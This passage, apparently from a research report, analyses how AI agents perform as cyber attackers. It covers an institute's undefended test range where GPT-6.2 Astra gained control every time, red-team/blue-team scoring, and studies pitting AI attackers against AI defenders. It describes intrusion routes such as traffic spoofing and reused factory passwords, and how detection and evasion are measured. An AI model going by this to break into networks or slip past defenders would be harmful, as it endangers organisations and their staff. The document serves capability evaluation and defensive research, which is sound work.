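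GPT-6.2 Astra was still faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, with a median run of 15.4 hours against 42.6 hours and less than half the cost. A perfect score over 12 runs leaves some doubt about the true success rate, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would win all 12 about 5% of the time.

### Which way each caveat pushes the result

The institute listed several differences between Zero Energy and a real company with similar security. Some make 100% too high a prediction of how often GPT-6.2 Astra would break into such a company, while others suggest that the model could do even better than it did in the test.

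The most important difference is the lack of a security team. Endpoint protection could react automatically, but no security operations centre monitored the network for attacks, and neither people nor AI systems responded to incidents. This makes the result too high for any company that has such a team, and probably inflates it more than all the other differences do.

An error in the router's configuration also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result therefore overstates what they could do as attackers starting from outside. The error matters much less for an attacker who already has a foothold, for example after tricking an employee, and the institute describes the models' position as "assumed compromise". The models still had to defeat the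 hardened services without a login. But the error weakens the claim that the range had no planted route, because it left an unintended way around the outer defences.

The institute switched off virtualization-based security, a Windows protection that isolates sensitive parts of the system from the rest of the computer. This protection did not work well on the range's virtual machines. One of its components, Credential Guard, protects stored login secrets from an intruder who has taken over the machine. Switching it off makes the result too high if any successful attack relied on secrets it would have protected, and otherwise has no effect.

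The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. This makes the result too high for a company that installs updates immediately, but many companies are slower, and for them the effect would be small or nil. The missing updates probably also helped the Astra models less than they would help an attacker who relies on published flaws, because the models were developing their own techniques and had no internet access. The lack of internet access lowers the result, since a real attacker could look up documentation and download tools.

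Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks. This gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search, so its size could make the result too high or too low. The range also has none of the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in real organisations. These are often the easiest to attack, so their absence probably makes the result too low.

The network has no cloud systems, which the institute acknowledges is unusual today. Companies that use cloud services rely on outside providers to check identities and run part of their security. Attacking these companies requires some different skills that Zero Energy does not measure, so the lack of cloud systems could make the result higher or lower.

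The ranges have no real users for an attacker to deceive, which makes the result too low. If the institute adds a security team, the missing users will lower the result in a second way, because an intruder on a real network can hide among thousands of employees logging in and moving files. Even a mediocre defender would notice an attacker that produced the only activity on the network.

The institute tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in public, so the result overestimates what ordinary users could do. But switching off the safeguards was the right choice for measuring capability. It also gives a better idea of what someone could do after bypassing the safeguards, or with the less restricted version that OpenAI gives to approved security users.

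The goal was also narrow. The models did not have to steal research, stay in the network for weeks or damage anything. An attack that requires these further steps would succeed less often, although administrative control would make many of them easier.

The institute noted that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve performance. These changes could not raise a score that was already 100%, but they might make the attacks faster or let weaker models succeed. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

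The result seems a reasonable guide to what an attacker who already had a foothold could do at a company with good preventive controls and nobody watching for attacks. The remaining differences between the range and such a company are uncertain, and some offset each other. Because the range had no responders, the result gives almost no indication of how often an attacker would succeed against a company whose security team works around the clock.

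### A floor for which kind of success

Thesis9 reports that the institute says its results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is correct for capability under the tested conditions, because the models have shown that they can find and carry out a new attack on this hardened network, and better elicitation would not make that untrue. A single success is enough to establish the ability, so the result bears directly on the criterion about novel attacks on hardened targets, one of OpenAI's criteria for its highest cyber risk level.

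Calling a score from an undefended range a "lower bound" is misleading if readers apply it to real break-ins, because the success rate may be lower on a network that someone is watching. A model that scores perfectly without a defender could have any success rate against one, so a perfect score narrows the possible rates less than any other score would.

The running times give some idea of what difference a defender might make. Suppose a security team has a fixed chance of detecting and evicting the attacker in each hour of the attack. The detection rates below are invented, but the running times come from the institute's tests.

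| Attack | 2% per hour | 5% per hour | 10% per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run (5.3 hours) | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median run (15.4 hours) | 73% | 45% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra, median run (42.6 hours) | 42% | 11% | 1% |

The percentages are the chances that an attack of each length escapes detection. With a 5% chance of detection per hour, the typical GPT-6.2 Astra attack would be about four times as likely to escape detection as the typical GPT-6 Astra attack, even though both models have perfect scores on Zero Energy. The calculation probably overstates the risk of detection, because a model spends some of those hours thinking or working on its own machine, where the defender cannot see it. But an attacker who tried to avoid attention would probably need more time than the models took here.

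Zero Energy provides no evidence about how well the models could hide. Their instructions gave them a target but no reason to avoid detection, and setting off alerts had no consequences beyond whatever the automated protection blocked. Even a full record of those alerts would not establish how well the models could hide, because a model that ignores alerts when they are harmless might avoid them when they are not.

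*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests. The first asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges (up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol), 30% of the medium ones (up from 15%) and 39% of the hard ones (up from 17%). Neither model solved any at the top level. On the second set, which requires a complete attack, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. The third set has 22 self-contained tasks on three subjects, one of which is evasion. GPT-6 Astra again did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved 20 of the 22 at least once.

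That total does not show how well GPT-6 Astra did on evasion. Counting a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once is a generous standard for evasion, because a single failure on a watched network could end the attack. Self-contained tasks also cannot show whether a model would stay hidden throughout a 15-hour attack. The comparison did not include GPT-6.2 Astra.

Zero Energy has automated protection on each computer but lacks the active monitoring and incident response that the institute also planned in April. The next version will test an attacker who starts outside the network separately from one who already has a foothold. That will remove the uncertainty about the head start, but measuring d will still require a person or an AI system to respond to the attacker.

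## How red-team and blue-team exercises are designed and scored

Security professionals ran exercises with live defenders long before anyone tested AI systems this way. The red team attacks, the blue team defends and, in larger exercises, a white team referees. These exercises can measure d, the chance that the defender catches the attacker at each step, but the organisers partly determine d when they choose the defenders and write the rules.

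### Who defends, and on what terms

A scripted defender is cheap, and testers can repeat the test exactly. An AI defender can change its tactics and still play hundreds of matches, but the test changes whenever the developer updates the model. Students are easier to recruit than professionals but probably catch fewer attackers. Professionals are the most similar to the staff of a well-guarded company, but Sperisen and colleagues warn that the result then depends on how good those particular people are.

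The quality of the defenders' information can change which defender looks best. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) compared a simple rule-based defender with defenders trained by trial and error. When every alert was genuine and none was missing, the rule-based defender protected the simulated network at the lowest cost. When the researchers added false and missed alerts, one of the trained defenders did better than the rule-based one. The trained defenders did significantly worse against an attacker trained the same way than against simple rule-based attackers.

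A warning also helps the defender. An administrator who knows that an attack will start at ten on Tuesday reads every alert that morning, but on an ordinary day she has other work and most alerts are false. In the 32-step example, if the warning raises d from 1% to 5%, the attacker's chance of success falls from 27% to 7%. An exercise with warned defenders therefore probably understates what an attacker could do to the same people on a normal day.

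If the administrator has a week before the attack, she can install updates and close unused accounts, which lowers p, the attacker's chance of completing each step. The result then reflects both this hardening and her response to the attack. Organisers who want to measure only the response can give her time to study the network but forbid changes until the match begins.

The rules also limit what defenders may change during the attack. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) used a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated users and an automated attacker. The defenders could only switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network. They could not reset a stolen password, so almost any useful response also disrupted somebody's work. A real security team has gentler options and would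 probably do less damage while removing the same intruder.

Finally, the organisers decide whether the two sides keep what they learn between rounds. In *Adversarial Arena* (2026), a tournament about attacks on language models, attackers and defenders received rankings and labelled conversations after each round, so both could improve. The last round of such a tournament tests different opponents from the first. If only the attacker remembers earlier rounds, its success rate may rise because the defender starts afresh each time. If the organisers reset both sides, the result describes a first encounter, which represents a criminal who attacks each company once better than a spy who returns for months.

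How well an attacker learns also depends on what it finds out after a failure. *ACEA* (2026), another test of attacks on language models, generates the target's answer even when the defender has blocked the attack. The attacker can then see how strong its attempt was, though a real intruder seldom gets such detailed feedback. The testers can also distinguish a weak attack from a dangerous one that the defender barely stopped.

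### Four formats

Most exercises combine these choices in one of four ways.

| Format | Who responds to the attacker | What the result mainly shows |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Usually nobody | Whether there is a way in |
| Joint exercise | A blue team that learns the red team's methods as it goes | Which attacks the monitoring misses |
| Attack-and-defence CTF | A rival team, which is also attacking | Which team is better under a short time limit |
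| Live-fire exercise | A blue team that must keep services running | How well a team copes with a sustained attack |

In a penetration test, a company hires people to break in and report the weaknesses they find. Its security staff may notice the break-in, but the company often asks them not to interfere, so the format is similar to a cyber range without defenders.

In a joint exercise, often called a purple-team exercise, the red team tries one technique and tells the blue team what it did. Both teams check whether the technique raised an alert, improve the monitoring and try again. This is a good way to raise d, but it doesn't measure d well because the defenders know what to look for. Testers could still use the format to find out which steps of an AI system's attack defenders can see at all.

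An attack-and-defence CTF gives both teams the same job. *Cybersecurity AI* describes 15-minute contests in which the teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had full control of its own machine but knew only the network address of its opponent's. This makes the contest fair because neither team has an easier target. But 15 minutes leaves little time to investigate an intruder, so the format mostly measures how quickly a team can find and repair flaws.

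A live-fire exercise lasts longer and has a white team, which runs the network, imitates ordinary users, keeps score and settles disputes. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes a US student contest of this kind, in which the blue teams lost points when the red team got into their machines and stole data. The format is realistic, but organisers can rarely run it again with one condition changed. *CTFusion* (2026) entered AI agents in live online CTFs but could not repeat each combination of model and agent because the contests ran for a limited time.

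### Scoring a match

A useful score for the defender has to include availability, the share of the time that services work for their ordinary users. Otherwise, a defender could score well by switching off every machine, which prevents break-ins but also stops users from working.

Three other measures describe the attack itself. Time to detection runs from the attacker's first action until the defender recognises the intrusion; an unread alert does not count. Time to containment runs from detection until the attacker loses its last foothold. Some organisers measure it from the start of the attack instead, so published times may not be comparable. The share of objectives reached is the fraction of its goals that the attacker achieved.

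Suppose a match in the forty-computer office lasts 120 minutes. The attacker starts on the receptionist's laptop and has four objectives: take over a second computer, steal an administrator's password, open the payroll database and copy the records out. The office has three services: mail, payroll and file storage.

The attacker takes over a second computer after 12 minutes. At minute 30, the administrator reads an alert and realises someone has broken in. The attacker steals a password at minute 40 and opens the payroll database at minute 60. At minute 75, the administrator removes the attacker from the last machine, before it has copied anything out. During the clean-up, she takes payroll offline for 30 minutes and mail for six.

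Her time to detection was 30 minutes and her time to containment was 45. The attacker reached three of its four objectives, or 75%. The office lost 36 of 360 service-minutes (three services over 120 minutes), so availability was 90%.

The table compares her with a defender who disconnects everything at the first alert, in minute 5, and with an office that has no defender. The total is a weighted average of availability and the share of objectives the attacker failed to reach.

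| | Administrator | Disconnects everything | No defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | 30 min | 5 min | Never |
| Time to containment | 45 min | 0 min | Never |
| Objectives reached | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Availability | 90% | 4% | 100% |
| Total, equal weights | 57.5 | 52.1 | 50 |
| Total, 80% on stopping the attacker | 38 | 80.8 | 20 |
| Total, 80% on availability | 77 | 23.3 | 80 |

Each of the three scores highest under one set of weights. With 80% of the weight on availability, the office scores highest with no defender, because this attacker steals the records without interrupting anything. The ranking depends on the weights the organisers choose, and no choice is neutral. Publishing the four measures separately lets readers apply their own weights.

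In a 37-machine cyber range, Nyberg and colleagues found that their rule-based defender blocked the attacker effectively but greatly reduced availability because it reacted to every alert. Five people with experience of analysing logs handled false alarms better and achieved the lowest overall cost.

Availability can also dominate the score without the designers intending it. In the contests in *Cybersecurity AI*, a team could earn 300 points by capturing both of its opponent's flags and up to 200 by keeping its own services running. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, most often because neither team captured a flag and both kept all their services running. Only three of the 11 decisive matches were decided by a captured flag. In one match, a team captured a flag worth 100 points but lost 100 for availability, so it drew with an opponent that had captured nothing.

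A defender may also get credit for the attacker's mistakes. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a "defense rate" that counts every step at which the attacker failed or ended up in a decoy. The paper warns that some of those attacks would have failed anyway, and uses the rate only as a supporting measure. Average detection time can also make a defender look better than it is, because it leaves out missed attacks. A defender that catches only the clumsiest tenth of intruders, but does so within a minute, gets an excellent average. Organisers therefore need to report the share of attacks detected as well.

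*BlueSTAR* (2026) proposes scoring the whole match instead of its final state. The score starts at 1, falls as the attacker gains access and is averaged over time, so an intruder who controls a server for an hour lowers it more than one who controls it for a minute. Defenders also lose points for unnecessary disruption. They lose 1.0 for isolating a machine where the attacker is not present and 0.3 for restarting it, with larger deductions near valuable systems. The paper compares each defender with a run in which nobody responds, to measure how much of the containment was due to the defender.

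### One defender's scores against ten attackers

CAGE Challenge 4 is a simulated company network on which researchers compare programs trained to defend it. A team of five defending agents loses points when simulated users lose work or cannot reach a service, and when the attacker does damage. Scores are therefore negative, and closer to zero is better. For their November 2026 audit, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski reran the two defenders that other researchers use as reference points, KEEP and H-MARL Expert.

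KEEP's average score ranged from −98.52 to −1,115.65 depending on the attacker. Each average covered 100 episodes of 500 steps, and KEEP and the 100 starting conditions were the same for every attacker. Against the benchmark's standard attacker, KEEP scored −187.32. Seven of eight alternative attackers from an earlier study did less damage than the standard one, and KEEP's best score came against one of those seven. Its worst came against Wrecker, which Rice and colleagues wrote by hand.

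Wrecker has the same actions as the standard attacker but chooses among them differently. It moves faster towards full control of a machine, spends more of its time on disruption and keeps returning to machines it already controls. It chooses actions with fixed probabilities, so it does not adapt to KEEP. Even so, replacing the standard attacker with Wrecker multiplied KEEP's losses by six. An attacker that searched for KEEP's weaknesses might do more damage, although the audit did not test one.

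H-MARL Expert's score fell from −136.43 to −842.76 under the same change. It beat KEEP against both attackers, so in this case the ranking stayed the same even though the scores changed. Rice and colleagues still warn against treating a ranking from one attacker as evidence about another.

A defender that does nothing scores −6,592.68 against the standard attacker, so KEEP prevents about 97% of that loss. To calculate the same share for Wrecker, testers would need to run the do-nothing defender against Wrecker too. Without that run, they cannot tell how much of KEEP's lower score against Wrecker comes from a more destructive attacker and how much from a less effective defence.

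Some of the variation came from KEEP itself, which chooses its actions partly at random. The standard evaluation does not fix those random choices, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, more than the 4.65 points between first and second place on the public leaderboard. When KEEP always took its most probable action instead, its score against the standard attacker dropped to −552.22.

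The scoring rules also included a one-point penalty that the challenge's published reward tables omit. A defender incurs it each time it orders a machine restored from a clean copy, even if the simulator ignores the order because the defender is still busy with something else. This penalty made up 41.4% of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker. It also accounted for about 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert, so most of the gap reflects how often each defender orders restorations.

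Rice and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing a defender's score should state (1) which version of the defender they ran, (2) how they sampled its actions and how much the results varied, (3) what they scored and in which scenario, (4) which attacker it faced, and (5) how they counted actions. None of the five published comparisons they examined gave full information on even the first four. The same details matter when testers score an attacker.

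### Ratings depend on the field

One response is to play many attackers against many defenders and combine the results into ratings. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength and assumes that only the difference in strength matters. In the form that *SWE-Duel* (2026) uses for a tournament of coding agents, the chance that player A beats player B is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

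where a and b are their strengths. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely, counting a draw as half a win for each side.

The Elo system uses the same kind of curve but updates the ratings after each match. On the usual chess scale, a player rated 1,600 has a 76% chance of beating one rated 1,400. With a typical step size of 32, the favourite gains about 8 points for winning and loses about 24 for losing, because a loss is more surprising.

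Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so the zero point is arbitrary. *SWE-Duel* sets the average strength to zero, while *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates language models at games, sets the weakest model to zero. In its chess table, the strongest model has about 1,648 points. If a weaker model joined and became the new zero, every other model's rating would rise even if none of them played better.

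A rating is a poor measure of danger because it depends on the strength of the opponents. Suppose an AI attacker rated 1,600 wins 76% of its matches against defenders rated 1,400. A year later, both sides have improved by 200 points, and the attacker still wins 76%. A hospital that has kept last year's defences now faces an attacker 400 points stronger, which succeeds 91% of the time. The tournament results would be unchanged even though the danger to the hospital had grown.

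Fixed opponents help testers see whether attackers are getting better in absolute terms. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of programs that play a card game, also tested its best programs against a random player and a rule-based one that never changed. A security tournament could likewise keep a copy of each year's defenders, including some as weak as those in ordinary organisations, and test later attackers against them.

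Anchors don't guarantee every player a finite rating. *CoArena* (2026) notes that the model has finite best estimates only if a chain of wins and a chain of losses connect every player to every other, so an attacker that has beaten every defender has no finite rating. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy present the same difficulty, and the remedy is again a stronger opponent.

A single number also doesn't show which opponents an attacker is good against. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, tested an attacker based on Anthropic's Opus against several defenders. With one of the benchmark's prompts, the attacker succeeded in all 15 battles against a defender based on Google's Gemini in one scenario, but in only three of 15 against one based on Opus. In another scenario, it succeeded in two of 15 against Gemini and 12 of 15 against Opus. Because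 the weaker defender differed between the scenarios, a single rating for each defender can't describe both results. *Game Arena* (2026) similarly found clear differences in strength within each game it tested but no consistent order across games.

Ratings are useful for choosing opponents and seeing which system is ahead, but a risk assessment needs the results for each attacker against each defender, because a company wants to know about opponents like the ones it faces.

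### Isolating the opponent's effect

To measure how much an opponent changes a result, testers need to run the same AI system on the same network with no defender, with a scripted defender and with an adaptive one. The difference between the first two success rates is the effect of the scripted defender. The difference between the second and third is the effect of adaptation, provided that both defenders see the same alerts and can take the same actions. If only the adaptive defender can reset passwords, it might do better because of that power and not because it changes strategy.

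Suppose the AI system succeeds in 38 of 100 runs with no defender, 20 of 100 with a scripted defender and 7 of 100 with an adaptive one. The scripted defender reduces success by 18 percentage points, and adaptation reduces it by a further 13. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 13-point reduction is about 4 to 22 points. With only ten runs of each kind, the interval would be about three times as wide and would include zero, so the testers could not tell whether adaptation had helped the defender.

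The attacker's budget must be the same with and without a defender. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) found that DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of their CTF tasks with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with $2.10. A tester who gave the attacker the larger budget only when it faced a defender might miss a real defensive effect of about ten percentage points. An equal budget can still be too small, because an attacker that has to hide or recover from an eviction needs more tokens. Testers should therefore set a generous limit and record whether each failed run ended in eviction, an exhausted budget or something else.

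Refusals need to be counted separately from failures. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the CTF tasks, so its score of 0% doesn't measure its ability. If a model refuses more often when its instructions mention a live security team, its success rate will fall in the defended runs even if the team does nothing.

For the same reason, the attacker should receive identical instructions in all three conditions. If the instructions mention a defender only when one is present, the attacker may slow down, and the testers will mistake the effect of its caution for the effect of the defence. Telling the attacker in every condition that somebody may be watching avoids this, though it will probably lower the success rate on the undefended network compared with earlier static tests.

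If the adaptive defenders are people, testing ten administrators against ten attacks each would show more about how much defenders vary than testing one administrator against 100. Testers could measure learning by comparing how each administrator handled the first and last attacks. They could also restore the network to its original state between attacks so that earlier repairs did not carry over.

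Published studies have used parts of this design. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same scenarios with and without AI defenders, which covers the first and third conditions. In the cyber range study by Nyberg and colleagues, scripted, trained and human defenders, all limited to the same two responses, faced the same automated attacker. The two-hour limit was roughly the time the attacker needed when nobody resisted. Because the study was designed to compare defenders, it does not show how the effect of a human opponent would change with a more capable attacker.

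## AI attackers against AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attack the same networks with and without an AI defender. They report that the defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, but that range covers only the better defences. The attacker still captured 60 to 70% of the flags when one defender guarded a single machine in a larger network, and it took 11 of the 13 machines it had found (85%) when a smaller model defended a simulated company.

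### Guarding one machine or all of them

The simplest tests ran on MHBench, an open-source platform for simulated networks, and each lasted 60 minutes. One network had six machines and six flags, and the other had thirty of each. The researchers tried putting one defender on a single machine, giving every machine its own defender, and letting one defender control all the machines from a central management computer.

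| Defenders | Flags captured, six machines | Flags captured, thirty machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One, guarding a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding a single machine achieved little because the attacker had other ways in. On the small network, it went through a second web server with the same flaw as the guarded one, and the large network had ten such servers. In one of the three placements on the large network, the attacker got 21 flags, one more than with no defender, which gives some idea of how much results vary between sessions.

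The researchers say in their introduction that the attacker captured 100% of the flags on both networks when there was no defender. On the larger network it actually captured 67%, because it never found the route to the part of the network that held the last ten flags. Their measure of defensive success counts those ten flags in the defender's favour. As a result, a defender on a database that the attacker never reached scored 33%, although the attacker captured the same 20 flags as it had with no defender.

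The zeros on the large network came from firewalls that rejected all traffic by default. This made every server unreachable and would have shut out customers and staff along with the attacker. The researchers scored only captured flags, so the defenders were not penalized for blocking legitimate traffic. In the forty-computer office, the defender who disconnected everything at the first alert also cut off legitimate users.

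The defenders also did most of this work before the attack had made much progress. They finished their initial hardening within 3 to 15 minutes, whereas an attacker facing no defender needed 22 minutes to capture its first flag on the large network and 29 minutes on the small one. So most of the effect probably came from hardening the network early, which a careful administrator could have done the day before, and little from reacting to the attacker. Testers could check this by letting a defender harden the network, then removing the defender before starting the attack. If the attacker still captured nothing, the defender's reactions would have made no difference.

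### A company network and a military one

The larger tests used two training networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies military and government exercises. Its staff co-wrote the study. One network simulates a technology company. The other, a military intelligence scenario, simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defenders started 30 minutes before the attacker, with administrator passwords and a full description of the network. The researchers tried Opus 4.6 as a defender, as well as a smaller model, alias2-mini, designed to run on a customer's own hardware.

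| Network | Defender | Session length | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Military | None | 11 h 24 min | 8 of 15 |
| Military | None | 10 h 5 min | 3 of 15 |
| Military | None | 22 h 18 min | 16 of 15 |
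| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

The company network had about 20 machines, of which the attacker discovered 13. The study's figure of 45% fewer machines compares the 6 taken when Opus 4.6 was defending with the 11 taken in the better undefended session. The 55% at the top of the headline range is those 6 machines as a share of the 11. As a share of the 13 discovered, they would be 46%. The count of 16 out of 15 on the military network includes machines belonging to a simulated earlier intruder, which were not part of the original 15.

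One of the undefended sessions on the company network also ended with six machines, because several workstations crashed. The fall from 11 to 6 is therefore weak evidence that the defender protected anything. Better evidence is that the session with Opus 4.6 defending lasted about three times as long as the faster undefended one.

The defender may not have caused all of that delay. In sessions longer than eight hours, the agents' software compressed its record of earlier work to save space and lost passwords and scan results, which the attacker then had to find again. A session three times as long leaves much more time for this to happen.

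The attacker won on the company network because the defender, Opus 4.6, left the factory passwords on the monitoring software. Opus 4.6 had changed the passwords across the network and blocked more than 6,000 attempts to guess one, but the monitoring software's logs had recorded those changes. The attacker found a new administrator password in the logs and used it to take over the whole network. In the step model, the defender lowered the attacker's chance of completing most steps but raised it for one, which was enough for the attacker to win.

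The smaller model, alias2-mini, noticed the attack sooner but did worse. It detected suspicious connections after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. The researchers call this ten times faster, but by their own figures it was about six times faster. Alias2-mini also removed an earlier intruder's malware, which Opus 4.6 had left in place. But it changed none of the network's passwords, and it split its effort among 66 parallel agents, most of which worked on things the attacker wasn't using.

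The weaker defender locked itself out of the network altogether in the fourth hour. By then this hardly mattered, because the attacker had stolen the network's password database after 1 hour and 44 minutes. Against Opus 4.6, the attacker took about four and a half hours to steal it. The better defender therefore delayed the theft, which is probably the moment a real company would dread most, by a little under three hours.

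The step model includes a detection chance d and assumes that a defender who notices an intruder also removes it. Across the four defended sessions, the defender noticed the attacker three times and removed it once. An exercise that recorded only detection times would have ranked alias2-mini as the better defender of the company network.

The only removal was on the military network, where Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker tried for the next six hours to get back in and failed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe this as a drop from 16 machines to none, but three is a fairer starting point. The undefended attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take 16 machines, while the defended session lasted less than seven hours. In an undefended session of similar length, the attacker took only three.

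Even three may be too high. On the same network, alias2-mini mistakenly put its new firewall rules on its own computer, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack. This was nearly a test without a defender, yet the attacker also took no machines in more than four and a half hours. The researchers credit the strong passwords and automatic limits on password guessing that were already in place. Opus 4.6 clearly blocked the attacker, but the attacker might have got nowhere in seven hours even without a defender.

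### Twenty matches on two networks

With one session for each condition, a single lucky guess or crashed workstation could change the outcome. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of 20 matches. They instructed Opus 4.6 to imitate each of five hacking groups linked to the Russian, Chinese or North Korean state. Each imitation attacked a company network and a military network, and each network was defended once by Opus 4.6 and once by alias2-mini. Every match lasted about six hours, including the defender's 30-minute head start.

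The attacker won all ten matches on the company network, taking over 2 to 12 machines in each. It won none of the ten on the military network, where either the defender held off the attack or the match ended in a stalemate. If the two networks had been equally hard to attack, a split this complete would occur by chance about once in 90,000 times. The choice of defending model made no difference to who won.

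Balassone and colleagues treat the network's layout as a major barrier in its own right, though not necessarily a more important one than the defender's skill. Their evidence includes the earlier attacks without a defender, which took about 4 hours on the company network and 48 on the military one.

Those times also suggest that the ten successful defences may owe as much to the time limit as to the network or the defenders. The attackers had five and a half hours per match, which was enough to take over the company network without a defender but far too little for the military one. The researchers argue that longer matches would have changed nothing, because the attackers on the military network had run out of promising routes and kept repeating the same scans. However, in the earlier study an undefended attacker on the military network got much further in its 22-hour session than in any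 shorter one. Because all 20 matches included a defender, they can't settle the question.

"Layout" also covers several things that a defender can change. In eight of the ten company matches, the attacker took over the software that the defender used to manage the network's computers and issued its own commands through it. In the April study, attackers got into that software with a factory password that neither defending model had changed. If they used the same password in June, a defender with half an hour and full access could have closed that route in most of the lost matches. Both AI defenders might have overlooked the same thing, in which case the matches show that the two were poor in the same way, but are little evidence of what a skilled defender could do on that network.

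Skill may also have affected how much the company lost. The count of wins is the same whether the attacker took two machines in a match or twelve. In the April sessions, Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini both lost the company network, but only Opus 4.6 noticeably delayed the attacker.

The attacker kept using the defender's management software whichever of the five groups it was imitating, although none of its instructions told it to. All five imitations were the same model with different instructions, so the ten company matches are closer to repeated attempts by one attacker than to attempts by five. A company facing five real groups might meet a wider range of methods and need a wider range of defences.

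### Repairs and the clock

In October 2026, researchers from 2077AI, several University of California campuses and other institutions published CyberArena, a tournament with far more matches. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology press, describes 466 valid matches among 12 AI systems. In each match, both systems attack their opponent's service while defending their own over three 20-minute rounds. New flags appear in each round, but repairs carry over, so an attack that worked in the first round may fail in the second.

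Of the 40 tasks, 14 come from well-known attack-and-defence contests and 26 are based on publicly known flaws in open-source software. The researchers first gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 two tries at each task with no defender, and all three models solved the same 30. In the third round of matches against defenders on those 30 tasks, the models captured the flag 52%, 37% and 35% of the time, respectively.

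This is the clearest case so far of an opponent revealing differences between models that a static test could not. The three models scored the same on the undefended tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol was well ahead in the matches. It won 83% of its matches overall. Claude Opus 5, which joined the tournament later, won 86%, and no other system won more than 59%.

Several things besides the repairs could have contributed to the fall from 100% to 52%. Each round lasted only 20 minutes, and the attacker had to spend some of that time looking after its own service. The researchers also chose the 30 tasks because all three models had solved them, which favours tasks where a model got lucky. For example, if a task counts as solved after one success in two tries, a model with a 75% chance on each try would solve it 94% of the time. The task would usually make the list, but the model would still fail a quarter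 of single attempts with no opponent.

As a hypothetical example, if GPT-5.6 Sol would capture 90% of the flags in a busy 20-minute round against an opponent that made no repairs, then repairs lowered its capture rate by 38 percentage points. If it would capture only 65%, repairs lowered the rate by 13 points, and the time limit and the choice of tasks account for most of the fall. Matches with the same time limit but no repairs allowed would show which case is closer to the truth.

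Comparing the first round with the third helps somewhat in measuring what repairs achieve, since both last 20 minutes and repairs accumulate between them. But systems also make repairs during the first round. GPT-5.6 Sol typically installed its first patch after 2.3 minutes, and the other systems' typical times ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. By the third round, the attacker also knows the opponent's service better, which makes attacking it easier. For both reasons, the decline between rounds would probably understate the effect of repairs.

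Other results suggest that the repairs helped. After losing a flag in one round, GPT-5.6 Sol lost another in the next round 44% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the others. It may have faced weaker opponents in some of those matches, but the difference fits with its faster patching.

In one match, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 4.8, whose repairs were more thorough but slower. GPT-5.6 Sol captured a flag after 0.7 minutes and patched its own service half a minute later. It then tested the patch with its own attack and fixed a similar flaw nearby. Opus 4.8 had independently found the same flaw, along with two variants that GPT-5.6 Sol had not exploited. But it held back all three repairs and installed them together after 18.9 minutes, long after it had lost its flag. Opus 4.8 never captured a flag.

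A patch didn't always end the contest, though. 机器之心 describes one match in which a patch stopped the attacker from repeating its earlier attack, another in which the attacker got around the patch, and a third in which something the attacker had planted before the patch kept working afterwards. The third case matters for real companies, which often assume that installing an update also removes any attacker who got in earlier.

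Few companies could patch anything in 2.3 minutes. They normally have to notice the flaw, write or obtain a fix, test it and get permission to install it. In CyberArena, the defenders also know from the start that an attacker is coming and that their service has a flaw. The tournament therefore probably overstates how much repairs would reduce an attacker's success against an ordinary company in the first 20 minutes. But real attackers and defenders can usually take longer than 20 minutes.

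Another way to separate repairs from speed is to have the attacker and defender take turns. *ZERO-APT* (2026) describes a system in which an AI attacker makes one move, an AI defender inspects the logs, and an AI judge decides who won the round. The match continues until the attacker reaches its goal or uses up its rounds, between 8 and 12 depending on the scenario. Thinking for 18 minutes would not put Opus 4.8 at a disadvantage in such a match. Turn-taking can show whether a defender recognises an attack and chooses a sensible response, but not whether it would have responded in time. Testers could estimate how much speed alone affects the results by running the same models both in turns and in real time.

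### What the defenders had to keep running

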